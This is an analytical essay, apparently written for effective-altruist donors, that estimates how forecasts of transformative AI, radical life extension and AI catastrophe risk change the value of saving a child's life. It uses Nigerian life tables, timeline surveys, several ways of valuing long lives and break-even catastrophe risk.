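| Chance of surviving the delay (p) | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Expected years gained (V) | 62 | 91 | 1,267 |

In the low setting, medicine cures many diseases but doesn't slow ageing. The child is 45 when the new treatments arrive, with 20 ordinary years left, and gains another 20. The middle setting assumes that medicine slows ageing substantially. If the child starts treatment at 30, they would have about 86 years left if it halved the yearly growth in risk from ageing, and 120 if it extended their lifespan to 150. Coey reaches a similar number by a different method: if medicine stopped a seventy-year-old's risk of death from rising, that person could expect about 50 more years instead of 15. The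 high setting uses Bostrom's figure and assumes that treatment arrives at the fast end of Amodei's forecast.

Combining values from different columns shows how much the result depends on L. With 1,400 years but the low values for access and delay, the child still gains about 184 years, twice the middle result. With easy access and a short delay but no treatment for ageing, the total stays below 80 years. A long delay matters little for a child if the treatment eventually comes, because most children would survive the wait, though many older people would not.

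The middle column is also a poor estimate of the average. A donor who gave the low and middle settings a 40% chance each and the high setting 20% would get an average of about 314 years, with four-fifths of it coming from the high setting. The donor's estimate would therefore depend mostly on the chance that ageing stops almost completely, the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

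## Working out who would live to see it

This medicine can't help someone who dies before it arrives. That hardly matters in the base case, because the five-year-old will almost certainly live another ten years. It matters a great deal for a sixty-year-old, and for people of any age if the medicine is forty years away. To account for these deaths, a donor needs probabilities for when the medicine will arrive and for whether someone saved at a given age will still be alive then.

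### When transformative AI might arrive

Forecasts from 2026 disagree by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give one of the shortest in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November. They think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably exist in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of existing before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

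The longer forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts in April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert's chances of AGI, if that happens, are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 to account for the chance that it doesn't happen gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

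Some researchers are in between. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, and gives about a 20% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

The experts' dates may be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI had progressed faster over the previous 18 months than AI experts expected, and that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) were further off. The survey itself includes an example. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, and a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May. But we can't work out from 18 months of underestimates whether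 2050 is wrong by five years or by twenty.

None of these forecasts is for arrival, defined here as the date when AI begins to change health and living standards. The table below adds three years to allow for the difference, and that figure is a guess.

| Arrival within | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 3% |
| 10 years | 80% | 11% |
| 20 years | 90% | 27% |
| 40 years | 95% | 57% |

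The long column uses the experts' figures and spreads the probability evenly between their dates. In the short column, only the 60% has much support. It is the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give for the end of 2027, plus a little for 2028. The later figures are judgements that allow for a deliberate slowdown or for the forecasters being wrong.

### Who would still be alive

Nigeria is a useful test because so many people there die young. GeoRank, a site that republishes United Nations life tables, lists its life expectancy at birth as 54.8 years for 2025, the lowest of the 197 countries it ranks. Nigerians who reach 50 live to 72 on average, and those who reach 60 live to 75.

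The same life table gives the chance of surviving from one age to another. Out of 1,000 newborns, 898 reach the age of five and 853 reach fifteen, so a five-year-old has a 95% chance (853 ÷ 898) of living ten more years. The other chances work the same way:

| Age when saved | Alive in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 89% | 77% |
| 5 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
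| 30 | 96% | 93% | 84% | 50% |
| 60 | 87% | 71% | 30% | under 0.1% |

Over ten years, a thirty-year-old is as likely to survive as a one-year-old, who still has to get through some of the most dangerous years of childhood. The sixty-year-old's chances are much worse, and the table probably overstates them. It is based on average risks, but someone who has just survived a stroke usually faces higher ones. If a sixty-year-old's risk were double the average every year, their chance of living ten more years would fall from 71% to 50%. Doubling a five-year-old's risk would only lower the chance from 95% to 90%.

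Combining the two tables gives the chance that someone saved today will be alive when transformative AI arrives. The calculation treats any arrival within an interval as happening at the end of that interval, and it ignores arrivals more than 40 years from now.

| Age when saved | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 48% |
| 5 | 90% | 48% |
| 30 | 87% | 39% |
| 60 | 69% | 13% |

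### How the ranking by age changes

Ordinary accounting counts the years of life saved, so it strongly favours the young. On the Nigerian life table, a five-year-old can expect to live another 55.9 years and a sixty-year-old another 15.3, so saving the child is worth 3.7 times as much.

Suppose transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years. In a catastrophe, everyone still alive dies. In a good outcome, everyone still alive gets the new medicine immediately and lives another 1,400 years on average.

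| Age when saved | Years gained without transformative AI | If arrival is a catastrophe | If arrival goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7 | 9.6 | 1,309 |
| 5 | 55.9 | 9.7 | 1,340 |
| 30 | 37.1 | 9.6 | 1,308 |
| 60 | 15.3 | 8.7 | 996 |

The child's advantage over the sixty-year-old shrinks from 3.7 times to 1.1 times in a catastrophe and 1.3 times in a good outcome. In ordinary accounting, that advantage comes mainly from the decades between 15 and 65. Those decades no longer set the two people apart in either outcome, because a catastrophe takes them away from the child and the new medicine gives the older person far more years than that. The remaining advantage comes from the difference in their chances of surviving the next ten years.

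The good outcome in this table depends on medicine that makes old people young again. Suppose instead that the medicine only stops ageing, so that everyone keeps the risk of death they had when treatment began. In Nigeria, a fifteen-year-old has a 0.37% chance of dying within a year and a seventy-year-old has a 5.3% chance. At those constant risks, the fifteen-year-old would live another 270 years on average and the seventy-year-old only 19. Counting from today, saving the five-year-old would then add about 266 years and saving the sixty-year-old about 22, a ratio of twelve to one. So a successful treatment for ageing could make the gap between young and old much wider than in ordinary accounting. Even with full rejuvenation, a five-year delay in access would hurt the older person more, since 28% of seventy-year-olds would die waiting but only 2% of fifteen-year-olds.

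If nobody treats ageing and there is no catastrophe, the ratio stays near 3.7. Most experts seem to expect something close to this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, even if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach only 95 in 2100, up from 79 now. That average could include a small chance of much longer lives, but it would probably be higher if ageing had stopped in most people.

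A late arrival of transformative AI also favours saving the young. If it arrives in 20 years and goes well, saving the five-year-old adds about 1,280 years and saving the sixty-year-old about 440, which brings the ratio back to roughly three. If it arrives in 40 years and goes well, the figures are about 1,120 and 16, because almost nobody aged 60 today will live to 100. If its arrival in 40 years is a catastrophe, saving the child still adds more than twice as many years, 36 compared with 15.

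How much weight a donor should give to age therefore depends a good deal on the forecast. The child is 1.3 times as likely as the sixty-year-old to be alive when transformative AI arrives on the short forecast, and 3.7 times as likely on the long one, which happens to match the ratio from ordinary accounting. A donor who believes the long forecast has little reason to move money towards older people.

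Even a donor who believes the short forecast should first check what it costs to avert a death at each age. Bed nets save a life for about $5,500. If a life saved at five adds 55.9 years and a life saved at 60 adds 15.3, a programme for sixty-year-olds has to save a life for about $1,500 to match nets. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, goes well and leads to medicine that restores youth, the programme could match nets at about $4,100 per life. Many more programmes would then be worth considering, but nets would still be a better choice than a treatment that costs $20,000 per life saved at 60.

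### Postponing a death by a few years

Ordinary accounting gives a low value to treatments that keep people alive for only a few more years, because delaying a death by five years counts as five years of life, while saving a child counts as fifty or more. Short timelines to transformative AI could raise the value of these treatments in two ways.

One is that the patient might live long enough to receive something better. Take someone who would die now but whose death a donor can postpone by five years. Suppose there is a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that the new medicine reaches a survivor who is already so ill. The expected gain is the five years plus the chance of reaching a long life:

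5 + P(arrival within 5 years) × 0.7 × 0.1 × 1,400

This comes to about 64 years on the short forecast and about 8 on the long one. Donors should treat the larger figure with suspicion, because it depends entirely on medicine that can rescue a very sick person almost as soon as that medicine exists.

The other way needs no new medicine. If everyone dies in ten years, postponing a death by five years still gains all five years, but saving the child gains only 9.7 of the expected 55.9. The postponement's value therefore rises from 9% of the value of saving the child to about half.

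Cook's model in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* applies this second point to charity in general. It divides a budget between "fast" programmes, such as pain relief, and "slow" ones, such as education. In one example, the best fast programmes do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. Moving the median date for AGI from 2040 to 2030 increases the model's recommended spending on fast programmes. Cook assumes that AGI cuts off the benefits of slow programmes. This is reasonable for schools, since an education may be worth little in a world where AI does most of the work, but not for programmes that keep people alive, because survivors can benefit from whatever follows AGI.

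HIV treatment is the clearest example. Antiretroviral drugs suppress the virus without curing the infection, so patients need them for life. A donor who expects arrival in ten years might have to pay for only ten years of pills, because a cure could then replace them. Suppose the patients are thirty-year-olds who would die very soon without the drugs but face the usual risks of death in Nigeria with them. About one in fourteen would still die within the ten years, so the donor pays for about 10.4 years of treatment per patient alive at arrival. Bed nets cost about $5,800 per child alive at arrival ($5,500 ÷ 0.95). HIV treatment would be cheaper than that if it cost less than about $560 per patient per year. If arrival were 20 years away, the threshold would fall to about $280, because the donor would have to pay for longer.

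These limits make HIV treatment look better than it is. Most people who start treatment would have lived for some years without it, so part of the money pays for time they would have had anyway. If a government or another funder would have supplied the drugs, the donor has added nothing.

Blood-pressure drugs are harder to justify in this way, because most people who take them would have survived the decade anyway. Suppose the drugs cut the risk of death from all causes by a tenth. Among 100 Nigerians aged 60, about 71 would be alive in ten years without treatment, and 73 or 74 with it. Each extra survivor would require nearly 350 person-years of treatment, so the drugs would match bed nets only if they cost less than about $17 per person per year, including clinic visits. For thirty-year-olds, who are much less likely to die in the next decade, the limit would be about $4. A donor who expects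 transformative AI soon should therefore look for patients at high risk of dying in the next few years, whereas a health ministry planning for the next forty years might reasonably start treatment much earlier in life.

### Whether the child would have been saved anyway

If AI is about to cure malaria, saving a child from it now might seem to achieve very little. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, relies on this argument when comparing donations with a career in AI safety. The post works out how much of its usual value a donation to GiveWell's top charities would keep in three scenarios:

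| Scenario | Probability | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| AGI goes well | 28.5% | 10% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% |

On average the donation keeps about 74% of its value, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to roughly $5,400. Nearly all of the loss in value comes from the scenario in which AGI goes well. Hazem argues that AI would then solve poverty and malaria within a few years, so the child "would have been saved anyway". Hazem guesses that the donation would still keep 10% of its value in this scenario, to allow for some delay in deploying the new technology.

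A cure that arrives in 2033 can't help a child who died of malaria in 2027. If AGI goes well, the donation keeps all of its usual value, and possibly gains much more if the child lives for centuries. Changing only the 10% to 100% raises the average from 74% to 99.8%.

The post also misreported two forecasts, which Hazem acknowledged in May 2026 after a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out the errors. Hazem had cited Samotsvety for a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, but the group's estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The AGI timeline that the post dated to January 2026 was from January 2023. Hazem did not change the calculation, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

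Using the 25% figure in the same calculation raises the probability of the catastrophe scenario from 0.2% to about 7%. The average stays at 74% because that probability comes from the scenario where AGI goes well, in which Hazem had already treated the donation as nearly worthless. Without the redundancy assumption, the correction lowers the average from 99.8% to about 93%, before counting any extra years from new medicine.

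Hazem's argument does work for deaths that would happen after the new medicine reaches the patient. For example, vaccinating a baby against hepatitis B mostly prevents deaths from liver disease decades later. If AI provides a cure in 2040 and it reaches everyone, a vaccination today adds little protection against a death in 2060. The argument also applies in part to nets handed out shortly before the new medicine arrives, because the medicine would have prevented some of the same deaths.

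Even for later deaths, a donor shouldn't assume that the medicine will reach everyone. Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In the survey on health and wealth, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many people these diseases would kill in 2050. The median answer was 1.65 million if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. By these forecasts, rapid progress would prevent about 70% of the deaths expected that year under slow progress. Many forecasters blamed the remaining deaths more on poverty and weak health systems than on a lack of new drugs.

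## Deciding how much a very long life counts

The calculations so far have added up years, so the child's nine-hundredth year counts as much as their ninth. A donor who rejects that may find that the argument loses most of its value. In the base case, the child gains 60 years without transformative AI and 1,410 if it goes well and brings radical life extension. Reasonable people could think the second outcome is 23 times as good as the first, or barely better. The better it is relative to the first, the more catastrophe risk the argument can withstand.

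### Five valuations of the same life

Let x be the number of years the child lives after the rescue. Each row of the table turns x into a value with a different formula.

| Valuation | Value of x more years | If x is 60 | If x is 1,410 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | x | 60 | 1,410 | 23.5 |
| Diminishing returns | x^0.74 ÷ 0.74 | 28 | 289 | 10.3 |
| Logarithm of total lifespan | ln((5 + x) ÷ 5) | 2.56 | 5.65 | 2.2 |
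| 3% annual discount | (1 − e^(−0.03x)) ÷ 0.03 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| Nothing past 70 counts | the smaller of x and 65 | 60 | 65 | 1.1 |

The units differ between rows, so only the ratios are comparable.

The diminishing-returns formula comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper uses a standard economics function called constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), u(x) = x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), in which γ sets how quickly extra years lose value. At γ = 0, every year counts equally. Bostrom's middle value for γ is 0.26, so the power in the table is 1 − 0.26 = 0.74.

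On a logarithmic scale, the value of extra years depends only on the proportion by which they lengthen the total lifespan. A child who lives to 65 instead of dying at 5 lives 13 times as long, and would have to reach 845 to gain as much again. With a 3% annual discount, each year counts about 3% less than the year before, so even an endless life would count for only about 33 undiscounted years.

Lifespans vary even without ageing, and allowing for this lowers the diminishing-returns ratio from 10.3 to about 9.5. The last ratio should be slightly higher than 1.1, because some children would have lived past 70 anyway and the formula excludes those years too.

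### Risk aversion over lifespan

The case for counting every year equally is that someone healthy at 900, with friends and plans, has as much reason to want another year as anyone else. But few people make choices about their own lives this way. Bostrom imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you immediately. Someone who counts every year equally would be indifferent, and would take the bet if heads came with an extra $10,000. Most people would probably still refuse. Under the diminishing-returns formula, a person would want at least a 60% chance of heads.

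Some evidence supports that threshold. In 1994, Stiggelbout and colleagues reported how testicular cancer patients valued a similar gamble. The median patient was indifferent between four more years in good health for certain and a treatment with an even chance of ten healthy years or death. The treatment offers five years on average, so the median patient would give up one expected year to avoid the risk. This implies a power of about 0.76, close to Bostrom's 0.74.

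The difficulty is extrapolating from ten years to 1,410. Bostrom takes the range of estimates from health economics to be 0.65 to 0.85, which gives ratios between 7.8 and 14.6, but some survey estimates are nearer 0.4, which would give a ratio below 4. He also tries an exponential formula, which usually fits the data a little less well and, with his settings, gives a ratio of only 4.7 in the base case. He applies both formulas to years already discounted for time and adjusted for quality, so that a successful future is worth about 65 years. Applying either formula to 1,410 undiscounted years takes it much further beyond the data, and we can't tell from choices between four years and ten which formula would still hold.

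In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom, Haggstrom doubts that most people value a thousand-year life anywhere near this highly. He suggests that if they were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for one, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, with no survey behind it. His main objection is that Bostrom would expose everyone to a risk without asking for their consent. A bed net exposes nobody to such a risk, and the child it saves would otherwise be dead. Still, if most people place little value on the later centuries, a donor needs some reason to value those centuries more on a child's behalf.

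Adding up years across people creates a further problem. One critic of Bostrom's paper imagines killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Averaged over the whole original population, that gain is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 that Bostrom's average person has left, so a simple count of years favours the killing. If each person's years are raised to the power of 0.74, the survivors' gains make up for less than half of what everyone loses. A donor who finds the deal monstrous may object mainly to the killing, but the example is also a reason to doubt that one person's extra centuries can make up for many people's ordinary decades.

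A risk-averse donor who saves a hundred children faces nearly the same gamble on transformative AI as one who saves a single child, but on a larger scale. A catastrophe would kill all hundred, and a cure for ageing might reach most of them. Saving more children averages out good and bad luck only when it affects each child separately, as with traffic accidents.

The logarithm implies much stronger risk aversion. The five-year-old with 60 years left would need about an 80% chance of heads to accept the coin flip. The logarithm also makes saving a one-day-old who then lives to 65 worth about four times as much as saving a five-year-old who lives to the same age, and nearly twice as much as giving the five-year-old 1,410 more years. Hardly anyone would endorse that, and GiveWell's weights favor saving the five-year-old. The logarithm is therefore a poor guide for choosing between charities that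 save children of different ages, though it may be a reasonable way to express caution about extremely long lives.

### Discounting later years

A 3% discount removes almost everything that radical life extension adds. The size of the discount makes a large difference:

| Annual discount | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 |
| 1.5% | 1.7 |
| 3% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.1 |

Economists discount future benefits for several reasons, such as that the recipient may die first, or may be richer by then and need the benefit less. The formula for expected years already includes the chance of death and catastrophe, so a donor who also discounts for them would count them twice. Bostrom instead discounts for "pure time preference", which means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later.

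People do seem to have such preferences, and Bostrom includes them because decision-makers often apply them. That may be enough reason to respect someone's impatience about their own life, but it is a much weaker reason to discount somebody else's. At 3%, a year of the child's life 500 years from now counts for about three million times less than a year today, even if the child is just as healthy and just as eager to live it. A donor with no attachment to 3% should probably use it to test how much the argument depends on the distant future.

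### Full cups and fair innings

On the last valuation, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", a person has had a full life by about seventy, and further years do them little more good. Those years needn't be worthless, and small changes in the value given to them greatly affect the result. If each year after seventy counted a tenth as much as an earlier one, the child's 1,345 years past that age would raise the ratio from 1.1 to 3.3.

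The "fair innings" view uses a similar number to make a different claim, about who should have priority when health care is scarce. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, such as "three score years and ten". On this view, anyone who gets less has been cheated, and anyone who gets more is "living on borrowed time". An eighty-year-old might enjoy another decade enormously and still have a weaker claim to it than a child who has had only five years.

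Bostrom points out that the two views give different answers if lifespans change. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, while the full cup would stay at about seventy. Fair innings supports saving the child with malaria in every future, since dying at five falls far short of any normal lifespan. Its implications for the later centuries of the child's life are less clear. Those centuries would be part of the child's fair share if everyone else received them too, but a bonus if only a lucky few did.

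Bostrom rejects the full cup because he thinks it confuses age with the things that usually come with it. Old people today often face pain, loneliness, failing abilities and the deaths of their friends, so it's unsurprising that many of us see limited appeal in living far past seventy. Rejuvenation would remove much of this. Bostrom also cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. People answering on the patients' behalf expected them to trade away more time, and patients still alive a year later would trade even less.

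This is good evidence against the strict version of the view, since these patients were well past seventy, ill enough to be in hospital, and still wanted nearly all the time they had left. It provides little evidence about the value of a person's tenth century of life. The patients also compared a longer life with a healthier one, so their answers don't show whether a year at 85 is as valuable as a year at 25.

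### If life also gets better

The ratios so far assume that a year after arrival is as good as a year now. The next table drops that assumption but keeps the ten years before arrival at their present quality.

| Valuation | Half as good | As good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 11.8 | 23.5 | 46.8 | 233.5 |
| Diminishing returns | 6.2 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 56.6 |
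| Logarithm of lifetime welfare | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 3% annual discount | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| Nothing past 70 counts | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.3 |

With a 3% discount or a full cup, the quality of a life matters much more than its length. If life after transformative AI arrives were half as good, perhaps because the child's country lost its industries and gained little in return, the child's 1,410 years would be worth less than an ordinary life of 60 years.

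The discount rate also affects which forecasts matter to a donor. At a 3% discount rate, if new wealth makes life in the child's village twice as good after transformative AI arrives, but the new medicine never gets there, saving the child is worth 1.7 times as much as it would be without transformative AI. If the village gets the medicine but not the wealth, the ratio is only 1.2. A donor who discounts at this rate can mostly ignore the debate about curing ageing and should think about who will share in the economic growth.

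Nardo measures how well a life goes by the logarithm of its total welfare, which depends on both length and quality. The model compares a child who dies at five with one who lives to 80, or to 1,000 if an artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives in 50 years. It counts each year after ASI as worth 1,000 ordinary years. Saving the child is worth 2.77 without ASI and 12.15 with it, or 4.4 times as much. Most of the increase comes from quality, because the ratio would be only 1.9 if years after ASI were no better than ordinary ones. Nardo says the numbers are "completely made up" and considers the ones for ASI too low, but the logarithm makes errors in them less important. Counting each year after ASI as worth 10,000 ordinary years would increase the ratio only to about 5.2.

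### The interests of infants

Bed nets, vitamin A and vaccinations save many children under two, and philosophers disagree about how bad it is to die at that age. On the simplest account, the more good life a death takes away, the worse it is, so the earliest deaths are the worst. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks this can't be right, because it implies that a fetus loses more by dying than a teenager does.

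McMahan's alternative is the "time-relative interest". The strength of someone's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely they are connected to the future self who will receive it. That connection consists mostly of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits that last from one time to the other. As *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) explains, an early embryo has no psychology, and therefore no interest in the life ahead of it. A newborn has a slight connection to its adult self, so death harms it at least slightly. The harm grows as the child develops, even though fewer years remain.

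Solberg and Gamlund (2016), in *The badness of death and priorities in health*, show how this could change priorities. They imagine six groups of a thousand people each, from 20-week fetuses to 70-year-olds, and assume that everyone saved will live to 86. Infants would gain more years than 15-year-olds, but some ethicists would give extra priority to people between 15 and 40, and society may have invested more in the adolescents. Solberg and Gamlund prefer an account on which the badness of death changes gradually with age. They suggest time-relative interests as an alternative to the discounting and age weights used in earlier estimates of the global burden of disease.

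Very long lives strengthen the case for saving the adolescent. In the ordinary example, an infant gains 86 years and a 15-year-old gains 71, so the infant's interest would have to be at least 17% weaker for the adolescent to come first. If transformative AI arrives in ten years and gives both of them another 1,400 years, their gains are almost equal, and the adolescent would come first even if the infant's interest were only slightly weaker. A donor who accepts McMahan's view and expects a good outcome therefore has more reason than usual to ask whether a charity saves babies or older children.

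McMahan's view might also reduce the value of the later centuries for everyone, since people's ties to their future selves normally weaken with time. He doesn't say how fast. As an illustration, if the ties halved in strength every 50 years, the ratio for the child in the base case would be 1.8, and if they halved every 200 years, it would be 5.3. This resembles discounting but has a better justification, because it depends on how much the person changes rather than how long we wait. If new medicine preserved memory as well as the body, the ties might weaken much more slowly.

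Measuring a rescue this way faces a serious objection. The child may have only a faint interest today in being alive in 2500, but if they are alive in 2499, they will probably care very much. McMahan himself argues that injuring a fetus can be wrong, even though the fetus has little stake in its future, because the injury may frustrate the interests of the adult it becomes. Someone who also counts the interests a rescued child will later have could value the rescue much more highly. McMahan treats early death differently because a child who dies never develops those later interests.

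### Whether it has to be this child

All of these valuations measure how much the child gains. That is the right measure on a person-affecting view, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up as being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On an impersonal view, new people count too, and a rich society after transformative AI might create enormous numbers of them.

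On an impersonal view, saving the child still adds one more long life to the total, even if society will create a trillion new people whether or not this child survives. The child adds less only if their survival prevents someone else from existing or makes others' lives worse. This could happen if society aims for a particular population, or if everyone draws on the same limited resources.

If a new person fully replaces the child's years after transformative AI arrives, then on the impersonal view the donation adds only the ten years before arrival, a sixth of the 60 it would add if transformative AI never came. If the replacement makes up for only 90% of the later years, the donation adds 150 years, or 2.5 times the usual 60. These comparisons assume that nobody would replace the child if transformative AI never came, which isn't quite true because some parents who lose a child decide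 to have another.

A commenter under Nardo's post argued that if ASI goes well, we could create many happy people more or less from scratch, so the number of happy lives in the future would depend less on how many people we save now. In the commenter's view, only a bias towards people who already exist would make ASI a clear reason to save more of them. Nardo replied, "Sure, I'm saying I have this bias," and added that common-sense morality has it too, since most people think it would be terrible to kill a thousand infants even if their parents then had a thousand more who were just as happy.

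Part of that reaction is probably about killing, which is worse than failing to donate. But most of us would also regret a thousand infants' deaths from malaria, even if we learned that a thousand others would be born later. This is decent evidence that existing people have some special claim, though it doesn't show that merely possible people have none. Haggstrom cares about future generations and objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves them out, while Bostrom has said that he doesn't necessarily endorse its person-affecting view all things considered. McMahan thinks we have moral reasons to create good lives, but that our reasons to benefit existing people are sometimes stronger.

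### Sharing a fixed stock of resources

Another commenter raised a problem that applies even to donors who care only about existing people. If society after ASI sets aside a fixed amount of resources for ordinary human welfare, saving a child now would leave slightly less for everyone else. The child's gain would come entirely from other people, whose lives would be slightly shorter.

Nardo answered that this matters only on an impersonal view, where people are interchangeable. If we simply count years, this seems wrong to me. The people who lose time also exist already, so a person-affecting view has to count their losses too. If the child gains 1,400 years after transformative AI arrives and everyone else loses a total of 1,400 years, the gain and the loss cancel.

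There is a better answer for a donor who values the later years of a long life less. Spread over eight billion people, 1,400 years comes to between five and six seconds each. If everyone else also lives for about 1,400 years and loses those seconds at the very end, the ratios change as follows:

| Valuation | Without the objection | With fixed resources |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 23.5 | 0.2 |
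| Diminishing returns | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Logarithm of total lifespan | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 3% annual discount | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Nothing past 70 counts | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The objection is strongest against the valuation that most favors saving the child. Someone who thinks the last seconds of a very long life matter little can still think that saving a child is well worth taking those seconds from billions of people.

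The premise is also doubtful, because one more survivor wouldn't noticeably change the rate of fatal accidents, which is mainly what limits Bostrom's estimate to 1,400 years. A society that could cure ageing might also produce far more than its members needed to stay alive.

The commenter also considered the possibility that the resources for human welfare grow with the population. The child's share would then have to come from something else, perhaps from "hedonium", a hypothetical form of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues more generally that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from the same resources, partly because they could exist in much larger numbers. On an impersonal view, the resources that keep one person alive for a thousand years might do more good elsewhere, and saving the child could even make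 the future worse. A donor who cares only about people alive today can ignore this concern, since those digital minds don't exist yet.

The commenter's last worry was that the future might follow the considered wishes of everyone alive when ASI arrives, and that one more person's wishes could make it worse. Nardo replied that the child might care more than most people about what effective altruists value, having survived because of them. Nardo also argued that nobody would choose a procedure that rewarded people for killing those who disagreed with them just before it began. The worry also seems weak because we have no idea what a five-year-old in Zambia will want for the distant future, so we can't say whether their wishes would make it better or worse.

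### Choosing between the valuations

Nardo recommends remaining uncertain between person-affecting and impersonal ethics, and a donor could take the same attitude to the five valuations. If the donor considers all five equally likely, the average depends on which rescue is assigned a value of 1 on every valuation. If it is an ordinary rescue, the rescue that leads to 1,410 years of life is worth 7.7 on average. If it is the 1,410-year rescue, the ordinary one is worth 0.47 on average, which makes the 1,410-year rescue only 2.1 times as good.

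The two calculations use the same donor's beliefs but give different answers, because the five valuations have no common unit and each choice of scale gives some of them more influence than others. It is safer to compare the options under each valuation separately. If a donor would choose bed nets under all five, the disagreement between them doesn't affect the choice. If bed nets come out ahead only when every year counts equally, the donor is relying on the valuation that least fits the choices people make about their own lives.

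## Adding the risk of catastrophe and finding where the argument reverses

The less a donor values a very long life, the less the possibility of one makes up for the risk that transformative AI kills the child at fifteen.

### If everyone saved dies in ten years

In 2022 Mikhail Samin posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?*, subtitled "Saving lives near the precipice". Samin wanted someone to redo GiveWell's estimates for a world that ends in 5 to 15 years. The new estimates would count only the years each person lived before the end. They would also have to give less weight than GiveWell does to averting a death at age five, because a child saved ten years before the end would still die young, at fifteen. Samin guessed that the order of the best charities might change a lot, and later expanded the question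 into a longer post.

A commenter on the same forum calculated how cost-effective saving lives would be if the world had five years left. If saving a life normally adds 40 years, five years is an eighth as many. A charity that saves a life for £5,000 would pay £1,000 per year of life instead of £125, and would have to save lives for £625 each to be as cost-effective as before. For the child in the base case, who gets 10 years instead of 60, cost-effectiveness falls slightly less, to a sixth. At $5,500 per life, the cost per year of life rises from about $92 to $550.

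These sums treat extinction as certain. One reply to Samin suggested allowing for doubt by adding the probability of doom to GiveWell's discount rate. A 20% chance over 20 years works out at roughly 1% a year. This is easy to put in a spreadsheet, but it overstates the risk if the rate continues after the 20 years. Over the child's 60 ordinary years, it compounds to a 49% chance of catastrophe, far more than the forecaster meant.

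Samin objected that a discount doesn't help a donor choose between charities, because that choice depends on the relative cost of the ways to save a life. That is right if the discount reduces the value of every charity's benefits by the same proportion, as it would for two net programmes serving children of the same age. But an annual rate reduces the value of later benefits more, which is why OscarD's proposal for a higher rate would have lowered the estimated value of deworming so much.

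The bigger problem is that all of these calculations leave out the futures in which transformative AI goes well.

### The break-even catastrophe risk

The break-even catastrophe risk is the value of c at which an averted death is worth exactly what it would be worth without transformative AI. In the base case with full access, the child lives 10 years if there is a catastrophe, 1,410 if there isn't, and 60 if transformative AI never comes. If every year counts equally, the break-even point is where

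10 + (1 − c) × 1,400 = 60

so 1 − c is 50 ÷ 1,400, or about 3.6%, and c is about 96.4%. A donor would have to think catastrophe 27 times as likely as a good outcome before the forecast made this rescue worth less than the life tables imply.

The other valuations need a slightly more general version:

break-even risk = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

The gain is how much better 1,410 years is than an ordinary 60 years, and the loss is how much worse 10 years is than 60. The units differ between rows, as before, but they cancel in the last column.

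| Assumptions | Gain if arrival goes well | Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 1,350 | 50 | 96% |
| Diminishing returns (γ = 0.26) | 261 | 20.5 | 93% |
| Logarithm of total lifespan | 3.08 | 1.47 | 68% |
| 3% annual discount | 5.5 | 19.2 | 22% |
| Nothing past 70 counts | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Equal years, but 10% access | 135 | 50 | 73% |
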